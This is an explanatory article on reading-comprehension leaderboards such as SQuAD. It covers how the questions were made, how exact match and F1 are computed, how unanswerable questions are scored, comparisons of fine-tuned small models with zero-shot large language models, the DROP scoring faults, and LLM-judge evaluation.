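# Small fine-tuned models against zero-shot large language models on reading-comprehension leaderboards: metrics, human baselines and ensembles

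## What a reading-comprehension leaderboard measures and which systems appear on it

A reading-comprehension leaderboard is a public table that ranks computer systems by how well they answer questions about passages of text. Each system gets the same passages and questions, and a scoring program compares its answers with reference answers that people wrote or marked in advance. The best-known example is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Stanford released in June 2016 and enlarged in 2018. Rajpurkar (2017), the dataset's lead author, describes reading comprehension in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset* as reading a piece of text and then answering questions about it.

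The first row of the SQuAD leaderboard gives human performance, and dozens of systems now score above it. Researchers have also compared small models trained on SQuAD with large language models, the general text-writing systems behind chatbots, and in some of these comparisons the small model scores higher. How much these results mean depends on details that a ranked table leaves out, starting with how Stanford collected its questions.

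### How crowdworkers made SQuAD

To build *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) randomly sampled 536 of the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest internal PageRank (a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page). They kept every paragraph of at least 500 characters, 23,215 in all. They then paid crowdworkers nine dollars an hour to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text, with about four minutes per paragraph. They told workers to write hard questions in their own words and to highlight the smallest segment that answered each one, and they disabled copy and paste in the interface.

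The highlighted segment is a span, a continuous piece of the passage. For example, one passage describes precipitation as water that falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". About a fifth of the answers are dates and other numbers, a third are proper names, and nearly a third are common noun phrases such as "property damage". The rest are mostly adjectives, verb phrases and clauses.

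For the questions set aside for testing, at least two more workers read the paragraph and marked the shortest span that answered the question. Each answerable test question therefore has three reference answers, which do not always agree. Stanford's handout for a later course gives this disagreement as part of the reason the human score is below 100.

In this first design every paragraph contained the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, saw that a system could therefore choose whichever span looked most related to the question without checking whether the text supported it. So they paid crowdworkers to write questions that the paragraph cannot answer. Each worker received a whole article, with the existing questions as models, and spent about seven minutes on a paragraph. The new questions had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to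 contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph about conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, but names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The Act is the plausible wrong answer to the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?"

SQuAD 2.0 combines the original SQuAD questions with 53,775 unanswerable ones written by the workers. When the researchers read 100 of the new questions, they found that seven did have an answer in the paragraph, so the labels contain some noise. Among wrong replies to unanswerable questions, roughly half exactly matched the planted wrong answer, for both systems and people.

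| Set | SQuAD 1.1 questions | SQuAD 2.0 questions | Unanswerable questions in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 87,599 | 130,319 | 43,498 |
| Development | 10,570 | 11,873 | 5,945 |
| Test | 9,533 | 8,862 | 4,332 |

Stanford split the data by article, so no article appears in both the training and test sets. The 2.0 test set contains 28 of 46 articles because the researchers dropped those for which they had no unanswerable questions. Unanswerable questions make up a third of the training set and about half of the test set. A program that always abstains, replying that the passage holds no answer, therefore scores 48.9 F1 on the test. The best system that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tried in 2018 scored 66.3 F1, closer to that score than to their human readers' 89.5.

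### The hidden test set and the table

Anyone can download the training and development sets with their answers, but Stanford keeps the test set secret, so a team that wants an official score has to submit its system as runnable code. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) explain the procedure in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*. CodaLab, an online platform for reproducible research, stores the code, the software environment and the command that starts the program. The team first shows that the job runs on the public development set, and Stanford then repeats the run on the hidden test set. This prevents teams from training on the test questions and lets the organisers rerun old systems on new questions.

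Scores on the SQuAD leaderboard rose quickly early on. In spring 2017, Stanford ran a four-week SQuAD contest for 162 student teams, and the winning entry's F1 of 77.5 would have placed in the top three on the public leaderboard three months earlier.

Each row gives a rank, a date, the system's name, its team and two scores out of 100. Exact match (EM) is the share of questions on which the answer is identical to a reference answer after some clean-up, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Most names carry a label, either "single model" or "ensemble", the latter meaning that several trained networks pool their predictions into one answer. These are five rows of the 2.0 table as Stanford showed it in May 2024:

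| System | Date | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | 2018 | 86.831 | 89.452 |
| IE-Net (ensemble), Ricoh; first place | June 2021 | 90.939 | 93.214 |
| Answer Dependent Classify (single model), YITU | January 2021 | 90.059 | 92.517 |
| BERT (single model), Google | November 2018 | 80.005 | 83.061 |
| BiDAF-No-Answer (single model), University of Washington | May 2018 | 59.174 | 62.093 |

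The newest entry at that point dated from September 2023, and no entry was a general chat model answering from a prompt. The submission rule is probably part of the reason, since a company that sells access to a model over the internet will not upload the model itself to Stanford. The official table therefore can't be used to compare small trained models with large prompted ones, and researchers have to run that comparison themselves on questions they can get.

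### Two kinds of system

Most of the leading entries rest on a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns each word of a text into a list of numbers reflecting the word's context. Developers first train the encoder on a great deal of ordinary text. Then they fine-tune it, which means that they train it further on labelled examples of the very task on which they will test it, here SQuAD's own questions and answers. The fine-tuned model gives every word in the passage a probability of being the first word of the answer and a probability of being the last. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, write the probability of a span that runs from word *s* to word *e* as

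p(s, e) = p_start(s) × p_end(e | s)

and their system returns the span with the highest value it finds. Some models compute the end without regard to the start. Either way the model can only point at words in the passage; it has no means of writing others. For SQuAD 2.0 the model also estimates the probability that there is no answer, and abstains when that figure passes a threshold.

These models are small by present standards. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, fine-tuned ELECTRA-base on SQuAD 1.1 in two passes over the data. ELECTRA-base has 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI unveiled in 2020, has 175 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021). That is about 1,600 times as many.

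A large language model of this sort generates free text, one word or piece of a word at a time, in response to a prompt. For SQuAD, the prompt contains the passage, the question and an instruction, usually to answer from the passage alone or to indicate that the passage has no answer. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets no worked examples and no further training. The zero-shot condition in *Language Models are Few-shot Multilingual Learners* (2021), for example, consists of an instruction in ordinary language and no samples. Few-shot prompting adds one or more worked examples to the prompt but, unlike fine-tuning, does not change the model's parameters.

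Chat-style models can phrase their answers as they like, which makes scoring difficult. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, found the models' output too irregular for F1, so they checked only whether a reference answer appeared somewhere in the reply.

The two kinds overlap, because a text-writing model can also be fine-tuned. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model with eight billion parameters, on 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 training questions. A headline can call either this model or ELECTRA-base "small", although Llama 3 8B is about seventy times the size of ELECTRA-base and is small only beside the largest commercial systems.

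### What the test measures, and what early systems had learned

SQuAD tests whether a system can find a stated answer in a paragraph supplied with the question. The system does not have to know the subject, judge whether the text is true or write more than a phrase. The questions are not trivial, however. Rajpurkar and colleagues classified 192 questions from the development set by hand and found that 64 per cent differed in sentence structure from the passage, even after paraphrase, and that a third involved synonyms. Only about 14 per cent required the reader to combine several sentences. Their simple statistical model chose the right sentence 79 per cent of the time and the exact answer 40 per cent of the time, so for that model much of the difficulty was in finding exactly where the answer began and ended.

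A high score also doesn't show how a system arrived at its answers. Two 2017 studies examined this in systems older than today's pretrained encoders. Their numbers are outdated, but the studies shaped SQuAD 2.0.

Weissenborn and colleagues suspected that a system could answer many questions with the crude rule of picking something of the type the question asks for, close to words from the question. One of their examples asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists several palaces and churches with their dates, and a reader can find the answer, 1688–1692, by looking for a date next to the church's name, without understanding the passage. They built a simple system, FastQA, along these lines, and it scored 77.1 F1 on the hidden test set, when the best single model on the leaderboard had 77.9. Marking which passage words also occurred in the question had raised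 an early version from 58.2 to 71.8 on the development set. In a sample of FastQA's answers, the rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 mistakes. They believed that other systems of the time had mostly learned the same rule, though they had inspected only their own.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested such systems by adding a final sentence to a passage that resembled the question but did not answer it. A program first altered the question, so that one about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became one about NBC and foreign distribution. It then combined the altered question with a stock false answer, "Central Park", to state that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that conflicted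 with the true answer. In another example, one leading system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered Jeff Dean.

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 development questions after adding a misleading sentence to each passage. In the harsher version of the test, which tries up to five sentences on each system and keeps the one that lowers its score most, the systems' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With a single sentence chosen at random, it fell to 46.6, while human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. Human F1 fell further on the harsher version, to 79.5, but Jia and Liang attribute much of that drop to ordinary slips, since up to five separate groups answered each question and one of them was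 likely to make a mistake.

Training on such sentences helped less than it first seemed to. It raised one system's score from 34.8 to 70.4, but the score fell to 39.2 when the researchers moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and changed the stock answers.

Pretrained encoders have reduced the problem but have not removed it. The ELECTRA-base model that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh fine-tuned on ordinary SQuAD questions scored 85.46 EM on the development set but 68.90 on Jia and Liang's distractor questions. Ordinary changes in wording do far less harm. Wu and colleagues replaced SQuAD passages with later versions of the same paragraphs from Wikipedia's edit history, and none of the sixteen fine-tuned encoders they tested lost more than about 1.5 per cent of its overall F1.

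### Two claims

People conclude from SQuAD scores that a small model beats a large one. In November 2026, Sekharan and colleagues reported an exact match (EM) score of 90.94 for their fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 public development questions. With zero-shot prompting, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.66 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.21.

The other is that a model beats people. Stanford HAI dates this to September 2018 for SQuAD 1.1 and to March 2019 for the harder SQuAD 2.0, ten months after its release. The first entry to beat the human F1 on SQuAD 2.0 scored 89.474, against 89.452 for humans.

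## How exact match and F1 turn an answer into a score

Both claims rest on scores that a short program computes without human judgement. This is possible because answers are limited to spans, so the program can compare one string of words with another. Rajpurkar and colleagues considered it an important benefit of this design that spans are easier to evaluate than free-form answers. The program reports exact match (EM) and F1, and Rajpurkar calls F1 the looser of the two.

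### From an answer to a number

Hugging Face's copy of the official SQuAD 2.0 scoring script first normalises the system's answer and every reference answer. It converts them to lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and reduces any run of spaces to one. For example, "The Bald Eagle Protection Act." becomes "bald eagle protection act".

The order of these steps sometimes matters. "A-bomb" becomes "abomb", but it would become "bomb" if the script deleted articles before punctuation. The script deletes only basic keyboard punctuation, which includes the hyphen but not the longer dash that Wikipedia puts between years. If the passage has "1688–1692" and a system writes the same years with a hyphen, the two strings still differ after normalisation and the answer scores 0 on both metrics. A system that copies its answer from the passage keeps the long dash and avoids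 this mismatch.

For EM, an answer scores 1 if its normalised string is identical to the reference and 0 if it is not. For F1, the script splits both strings into words and counts the words they share. It ignores word order, and it counts a repeated word only as often as the word occurs in both strings. Then it computes

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

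F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two strings. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a system can't gain much by returning the whole passage. If the passage has 100 words and the reference has two, precision is 0.02 and recall is 1. Their ordinary average is 0.51, but F1 is 0.04.

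Rajpurkar and colleagues found that when two crowdworkers gave different answers, it was mostly because one had included an inessential phrase, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose a system answers "monsoon trough" and the reference is the longer phrase, which normalisation shortens to "movement of monsoon trough". The strings differ, so EM is 0. Both words of the answer are in the reference, so precision is 1, and they make up two of its four words, so recall is 0.5. F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. If the answer and reference are swapped, precision and recall swap too, and F1 is still 0.67.

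Test questions usually have several reference answers. The script scores the system's answer against each of them and keeps the best result, so if another crowdworker had marked just "monsoon trough", the answer would score 1 on both metrics. Finally, the script averages over all *N* questions and multiplies by 100:

EM = (100 / N) × sum over questions of the best exact-match score

F1 = (100 / N) × sum over questions of the best F1

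Every question counts equally, whatever the length of its answer, but an extra word lowers F1 more when the reference is short. Adding one word to an otherwise exact answer lowers F1 to 0.67 when the reference is a single word and to 0.95 when it has ten.

### When the two metrics rank systems differently

An answer that matches exactly has an F1 of 1, and no answer has an F1 below 0. A system's F1 score is therefore never lower than its EM score, and the difference is the partial credit the system earned on answers that did not match exactly.

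Two systems can receive very different amounts of partial credit. Suppose a test has five questions, each with a two-word reference answer. System A gets three answers exactly right and two entirely wrong. System B gets one answer exactly right, and each of its other four contains the right two words plus two unnecessary ones. Each of those four answers has an F1 of 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67.

| System | Exact answers | Answers with two extra words | Wrong answers | EM | F1 |
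|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 73 |

System A scores 40 points higher on EM, while System B scores 13 points higher on F1. Which is better depends on the use. A person reading the answers would probably prefer B, which found the right words every time. Someone copying the answers straight into a database might prefer A, whose correct answers need no editing.

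EM and F1 also rank systems differently on the real leaderboard, though by smaller margins. On the SQuAD 1.1 table that Stanford showed in 2024, an ensemble named nlnet from Microsoft Research Asia has a higher EM than an anonymous single model named DPN (85.954 against 84.978) but a lower F1 (91.677 against 92.019). On SQuAD 2.0, an ensemble built on the pretrained model XLNet leads a single model named Retro-Reader on EM (88.592 against 88.107) but trails it on F1 (90.859 against 91.419).

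The choice of metric also affects how large a difference looks. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran more than 100 SQuAD systems on new questions about other kinds of text. On Amazon product reviews, the systems lost 17.4 points of F1 on average but 24.8 points of EM. On *New York Times* articles, XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and about 40 of EM, so many of its answers must have shared most of their words with a reference without matching it. Unicode punctuation, such as the long dash, does not explain the drop, which remained after the researchers replaced it with plain characters.

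### What partial credit is worth

A wrong answer can get the same F1 of 0.67 that seems fair on "monsoon trough", where the answer is right but slightly incomplete. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) describes a SQuAD question about what, besides many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference is "infrequent rain", and the wrong answer "rain" has an F1 of 0.67. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) gives another example, in which a composer's date of birth is 2 June 1943 and the answer "June 3, 1943" also has an F1 of 0.67.

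| Reference answer | System's answer | EM | F1 | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| movement of the monsoon trough | monsoon trough | 0 | 0.67 | Yes |
| infrequent rain | rain | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0 | 0.83 | No |
| Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | 0 | Yes |

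The last three rows also come from SQuAD questions that Bulian and colleagues discuss. The fourth answer is a different statement about computational complexity, but it shares five of its six words with the reference. In the fifth, the script deletes the apostrophe, so "Napoleon's" becomes "napoleons" and does not match "napoleon". The sixth gives the same rise in sea level in metres instead of centimetres.

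To find out how often string matching rejects a good answer, Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human ratings of SQuAD answers that did not match the reference. Raters saw the question, passage, reference and system's answer, and judged whether the answer conveyed at least the same information as the reference without adding anything misleading or superfluous. They accepted 55 per cent of the answers. Several raters judged some of the answers, and they all agreed in over 88 per cent of these cases.

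The researchers paired each answer with each of its question's references in turn, so the 55 per cent is a share of these pairs, not the share of a system's errors that are acceptable answers marked wrong. The result still matters for rankings, because raters accepted non-matching answers from XLNet and LUKE, two strong pretrained models, more often than those from BiDAF, an older and weaker system. The errors that the script records for a strong system are therefore probably more often acceptable answers than those it records for a weak one.

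Bulian and colleagues also object to treating F1 as a scale of correctness, with 0.6 twice as good as 0.3. Raters accepted a sizeable share of the answers at every level of F1 above zero, and rejected some with high scores. F1 is more useful as an average over thousands of questions, where it distinguishes systems that find roughly the right place in the passage from systems that do not. Chance overlap adds little to the average, since random guessing scored only 1.3 EM and 4.3 F1 in Rajpurkar and colleagues' first tests.

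### How extra references raise scores

The script keeps the best result over all the reference answers, so adding a reference can raise a system's score but never lower it. This is partly why Rajpurkar and colleagues had several workers answer each test question, because each extra answer can add another acceptable place for the span to start or end.

Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, measured the effect by adding other names for people, places and things to the reference answers. They took these names from Wikipedia and from Freebase, a large database of facts. With the new list, for example, "Tim Cook" counts as correct where the only reference was "Timothy Donald Cook". The systems' answers stayed the same, but their EM rose:

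| Benchmark | EM with original references | EM with added names |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 49.9 | 54.7 |
| Natural Questions | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| SQuAD | 18.9 | 19.6 |

The SQuAD scores are low because the system itself had to search Wikipedia for the passage. SQuAD also gained least because the database had other names for only about a third of its answers. Many SQuAD answers are ordinary phrases, while 93 per cent of TriviaQA answers are names of some kind.

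Si and colleagues checked 50 SQuAD answers that the longer list had turned from wrong to right and judged 47 of them correct, so most of the gain was deserved. But a longer list can also let in wrong answers: theirs included "France" as another name for "Paris", which is wrong when the question asks which French city the 1948 torch relay started from.

Two scores on the same questions are comparable only if both were computed against the same reference answers. Bulian and colleagues found that F1 came closer to human judgement as the number of references grew, so a score against one reference understates a system's performance more than a score against three.

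### Questions that have no answer

For a question that the passage does not answer, the script uses an empty string as the only reference. A system abstains by submitting an empty string, which scores 1 on both metrics for such a question, while any other reply scores 0 on both. Abstaining on a question that has an answer also scores 0 on both metrics.

EM and F1 are closer together on SQuAD 2.0 than on SQuAD 1.1 because about half of the 2.0 questions can't earn partial credit. ANNA, from LG AI Research, tops the 1.1 table with an F1 5.1 points above its EM. IE-Net tops the 2.0 table with a difference of 2.3 points.

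Extra references can't help on these questions either. The script compares strings after normalisation, so a system that replies "the" to an unanswerable question ends up with an empty string and wrongly scores 1. Sekharan and colleagues prevented this in their own scoring by recording abstentions before they normalised the replies.

Benchmarks differ in how they decide which questions are unanswerable. *BOS Summary* (2026) uses the same formulas for EM and F1 on QuAC, a benchmark of questions asked in a dialogue. Several people may disagree about whether the text answers a QuAC question. If at least half of the references are "cannot answer", the system must abstain, and otherwise the scorer drops those references. SQuAD instead labels a question according to how it was created. In the original SQuAD, 2.6 per cent of the development and test questions were marked unanswerable by at least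 one of the extra workers, but a system that abstains on them still scores 0.

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a program that always abstains, without reading the passage, scores 48.9 on both EM and F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set. It scores 50.1 on the development set, which has a slightly higher share of unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, the same program scores 0.

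A system that sometimes abstains has to decide when to risk an answer. Let *a* be the probability that the passage answers the question, and *s* the score that the system can expect from its answer if so. Answering earns *a* × *s* on average and abstaining earns 1 − *a*, so answering pays only when

a > 1 / (1 + s)

If the system is certain to match the reference wording, *s* is 1 and it should answer whenever the question is more likely than not to have an answer. If its chance of matching is only 80 per cent, it should answer only when *a* is above about 0.56. Expected EM is never higher than expected F1, so the best policy for EM is usually a little more cautious than the best policy for F1.

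The script can also make this choice after the fact. If a team supplies a no-answer probability for each question, the script finds the threshold that gives the highest total. It starts with the score for abstaining on every question, then accepts the system's answers one at a time, from the lowest no-answer probability to the highest. An answer to an answerable question adds its score to the total, and an answer to an unanswerable one subtracts 1. The script reports the highest total as "best" EM or F1.

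This search uses the correct labels, so a "best" score is somewhat inflated and isn't comparable with a score from a threshold that the team fixed in advance. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang chose each system's threshold on the development set and then applied it to the test set.

### One total for two abilities

Finding an answer and noticing that there is none are different abilities, and a SQuAD 2.0 score is a weighted average of the two:

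total = (share of answerable questions × score on them) + (share of unanswerable questions × score on them)

On the test set, 0.511 of the questions are answerable and 0.489 are unanswerable. The script scores the two groups separately, but the leaderboard shows only the total, so systems with very different results on each group can have the same score. For example, the best system that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tried scored 66.3 F1. A system could reach that total by abstaining on every unanswerable question and scoring only 34 on the rest, or by answering every answerable question perfectly and scoring only 31 on the others.

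The uncertainty shrinks as totals rise. IE-Net's 93.2 F1 would be impossible if it had scored below about 86 on either part.

Sekharan and colleagues published the counts needed to split current models' EM scores by whether a question is answerable. Of their 10,000 development questions, 4,990 are answerable and 5,010 are unanswerable.

| System | EM on answerable questions | EM on unanswerable questions | Total EM |
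|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always abstains | 0 | 100 | 50.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, zero-shot | 78.9 | 91.5 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, zero-shot | 84.6 | 88.7 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 93.8 | 88.1 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 93.9 | 94.6 | 94.2 |

Gemini's total is 1.45 points higher than Claude's because it does better on answerable questions, but Claude abstains correctly more often. With the same scores on each type of question, Claude would have the higher total if fewer than about a third of the questions had answers.

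The two fine-tuned Llama models have almost the same number of exact matches on answerable questions, 4,681 and 4,684. Nearly all of the larger model's lead comes from correctly abstaining on 327 more questions.

The split also shows that the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B's 4.3-point overall lead over Gemini comes entirely from answerable questions, on which a system has to reproduce a crowdworker's wording exactly. On unanswerable questions, the small model is slightly worse than Gemini and clearly worse than Claude. It may have understood more of the passages, or it may have learned how SQuAD's workers choose their spans, and EM can't distinguish between the two explanations.

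Sekharan and colleagues also report an "F1" for each model, but their formula is different from SQuAD's. They count the answerable questions that a model matched exactly (*M*), the answerable ones that it missed (*m*) and the unanswerable ones that it answered anyway (*w*), and compute

F1 = 100 × 2M / (2M + m + w)

This formula gives no partial credit for shared words and doesn't count correct abstentions. A program that always abstains scores 0 on it but would score 50.1 on SQuAD's F1 for the same questions. Claude gets 84.19, which is below its EM of 85.21, although SQuAD's F1 can never be lower than EM. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B gets 91.18, which can't be compared with IE-Net's F1 of 93.214 on the official leaderboard.

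## How string matching treats free-text answers from large models

Rajpurkar and colleagues designed EM and F1 for systems that copy their answers out of the passage. A chat model writes its own sentence, so it can name the right fact and still score badly. Some researchers shorten the replies before scoring them, and others ask a second language model whether a reply means the same as the reference. Either method can change which system ranks first.

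### Why a chat model adds words

A fine-tuned encoder selects a span from the passage, so it can't add "The answer is" before the answer unless those words appear there in the passage. It may still select too long a span, but training on SQuAD's short highlighted answers makes this less likely.

A chat model given only an instruction has seen no example answers in its prompt, and it can put its answer inside a full sentence or add an explanation or caveat. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) gave InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, 301 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches, without any passage. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, they report that the model tended to answer short factual questions with long statements full of extra information.

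With no examples in the prompt, 12.6 per cent of InstructGPT's answers exactly matched a reference answer. With 64 example questions and answers, 33.9 per cent did. Human judges rated 71.4 and 75.8 per cent of the same answers correct, respectively. The examples therefore raised the exact-match score by 21 points but human-judged accuracy by only about 4, so they probably helped mainly by showing the model the expected form of an answer.

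### What the extra words cost

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, give an example in which the reference answer is "Sweden", one system replies "Sweden" and another replies "The country is Sweden". The first reply has an F1 of 1. Chen and colleagues count all four words of the second, so its precision is 1/4, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.40. SQuAD's script deletes "the" before counting, which leaves three words and an F1 of 2 × 1 / (3 + 1), or 0.50. The second reply's EM is 0 under both procedures.

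In general, if a reply contains all *r* words of the reference and *k* other words, its F1 is 2*r* / (2*r* + *k*):

| Extra words after normalisation | F1, one-word reference | F1, three-word reference | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues also measured the effect on a whole benchmark, LoCoMo, which asks about personal details from long conversations spread over many sessions. They gave GPT-4o-mini the whole conversation each time and changed only the prompt that tells the model how to answer.

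| Answering prompt | F1 on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Prompt from the paper on SimpleMem, a memory system | 18.7 |
| Prompt from the LoCoMo paper | 36.1 |
| Prompt asking for a terse answer | 52.9 |

The 34-point range in F1 across prompts is wider than the 31-point gap between IE-Net, which ranks first on the SQuAD 2.0 table, and BiDAF-No-Answer. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole range to wordiness, but they compared the prompts only on F1, so some of it could come from prompts that changed which facts the model gave. They expect a smaller effect on benchmarks whose reference answers are short names and dates, because models answer those questions more briefly.

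A model's answers can also grow longer even when the instruction stays the same. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports that, across 171,228 answers, models wrote longer answers as they received more retrieved passages, while EM and F1 gradually fell. The share of reference words that appeared in the answers held steady, so the models were still finding the facts.

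One remedy is to shorten every reply before scoring. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) applies the same simplification step to the answers of all the systems it compares. *ScalableRAG* (2026) has a model reduce each reply to its final answer, or to a fixed phrase if the reply contains none. This step is fair only if it is applied to every system, and the extracting model can make mistakes.

### How scoring faults removed DROP from a leaderboard

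In 2023, wordy model output and a faulty scoring program made the DROP scores on the *Open LLM Leaderboard* useless, according to a post by Hugging Face, the company that runs the leaderboard and hosts open models and datasets. DROP is a reading-comprehension benchmark whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic on facts in a paragraph. Hugging Face had added it to the leaderboard three weeks before the post. Most models scored below 10 F1, including some that did well on every other test.

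The first fault was in normalisation, where the program converts numbers to a standard form. A reference of "10" becomes "10.0", for example. If a model wrote "10" and then started a new line, the program did not recognise the number and left it as "10", so a correct answer did not match the reference and scored zero.

The second fault was that the program stopped each reply at the first full stop, which cut "12.25" down to "12", so no model got a decimal answer right. The same rule let other replies run too long. Better models closely imitated the examples in their prompt, so they gave the answer, started a new line and wrote a plausible next question until they reached a full stop. The extra words lowered their F1 scores, so good models that wrote long replies scored below weaker ones.

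Hugging Face cut the stored replies at the first line break and recomputed the DROP scores, which then agreed well with the models' results elsewhere. This could not restore the truncated decimals. Fixing those would have meant rerunning more than half the examples, and the last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time. The scoring program also followed DROP's official code closely, so the faults came partly from the benchmark itself. Hugging Face took DROP off the leaderboard until someone wrote a new version of the scorer.

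Checking answers by program caused trouble again on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, this time with mathematics. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes using a better checker to re-evaluate all 3,751 models ever submitted.

### From learned matchers to LLM judges

The other remedy is to replace string comparison with a model that compares meanings. Researchers had built such models by 2019. One of the best known is BEM (BERT Matching), which Bulian and colleagues made by training the encoder BERT on their human ratings of SQuAD answers. BEM takes a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and predicts whether the two answers are equivalent.

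An LLM judge does the same job without special training. A researcher gives a large language model the question, the reference and the answer, and asks whether the answer is correct.

The most direct test of this on reading comprehension comes from Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. They chose four benchmarks that use EM and F1:

- Quoref, where the reader has to work out whom or what a pronoun or description refers to;
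- DROP;
- HotpotQA, where the reader has to combine facts;
- 2WikiMultiHopQA, which also requires several steps.

The study left out SQuAD because models had already nearly solved it. It took about 1,000 questions from each of the benchmarks it used, 4,193 in all, and excluded yes/no questions, which string matching handles well.

Eight open models from the Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, answered the questions. They were prompted to reason step by step and put the final answer between markers. Three other models, Mistral 7B v0.3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, then judged the answers. Each judge received the question, passage, reference answer, model's answer and six worked examples, and replied "correct" or "incorrect".

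To check the judges, Ho and colleagues drew 200 questions, 50 from each benchmark, and discarded 39 because the reference answer was wrong. Two of the researchers then labelled the 1,288 answers to the remaining 161 questions, eight per question. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

| Scoring method | Average correlation with human labels |
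|---|---|
| EM | 0.22 |
| F1, counting 0.5 or more as correct | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 as judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 |

Other cut-offs for F1 raised its correlation to 0.45 at most. The wording of the judge's prompt mattered little. Qwen did best, at 0.91, when it did not see the passage.

The gap between string matching and the judges is probably smaller on an ordinary mix of answers. None of Llama 3.1 70B's 161 labelled answers matched its reference exactly, yet on the full sets of about 1,000 questions it scored 61.0 EM on Quoref and 34.2 on DROP. A random sample would almost certainly have included dozens of exact matches. The labelled questions therefore seem to be mostly ones where string matching fails, which would also help explain why so many had a wrong reference.

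The judge's effect on the scores was large and uneven. These are the results on Quoref:

| Model | EM | F1 | Qwen 2.5 72B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0 | 76.9 | 89.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58.6 | 72.7 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.2 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3 | 61.9 | 70.7 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 45.5 | 62.3 | 87.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 33.7 | 46.6 | 61.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.9 | 31.1 | 81.2 |
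| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1.2 | 14.9 | 57.9 |

Mixtral 8x7B ranks seventh of eight models by exact match (EM) but third with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. On HotpotQA, it scored 7.1 by EM and 89.0 by the judge, the largest gap in the study. The smallest gap was 15.9 points.

### How far to trust the judge

Ho and colleagues counted every exact match as correct and sent only the remaining answers to the judge, so the judge could raise a score but never lower it. When they also ran the judges on all the answers, scores moved by at most 0.6 points for seven of the eight models and by up to 3.6 for Mixtral. The small changes are reassuring only about exact matches, which a judge that sees the reference will nearly always accept. Both procedures inflate a score when the judge accepts wrong answers that failed exact match.

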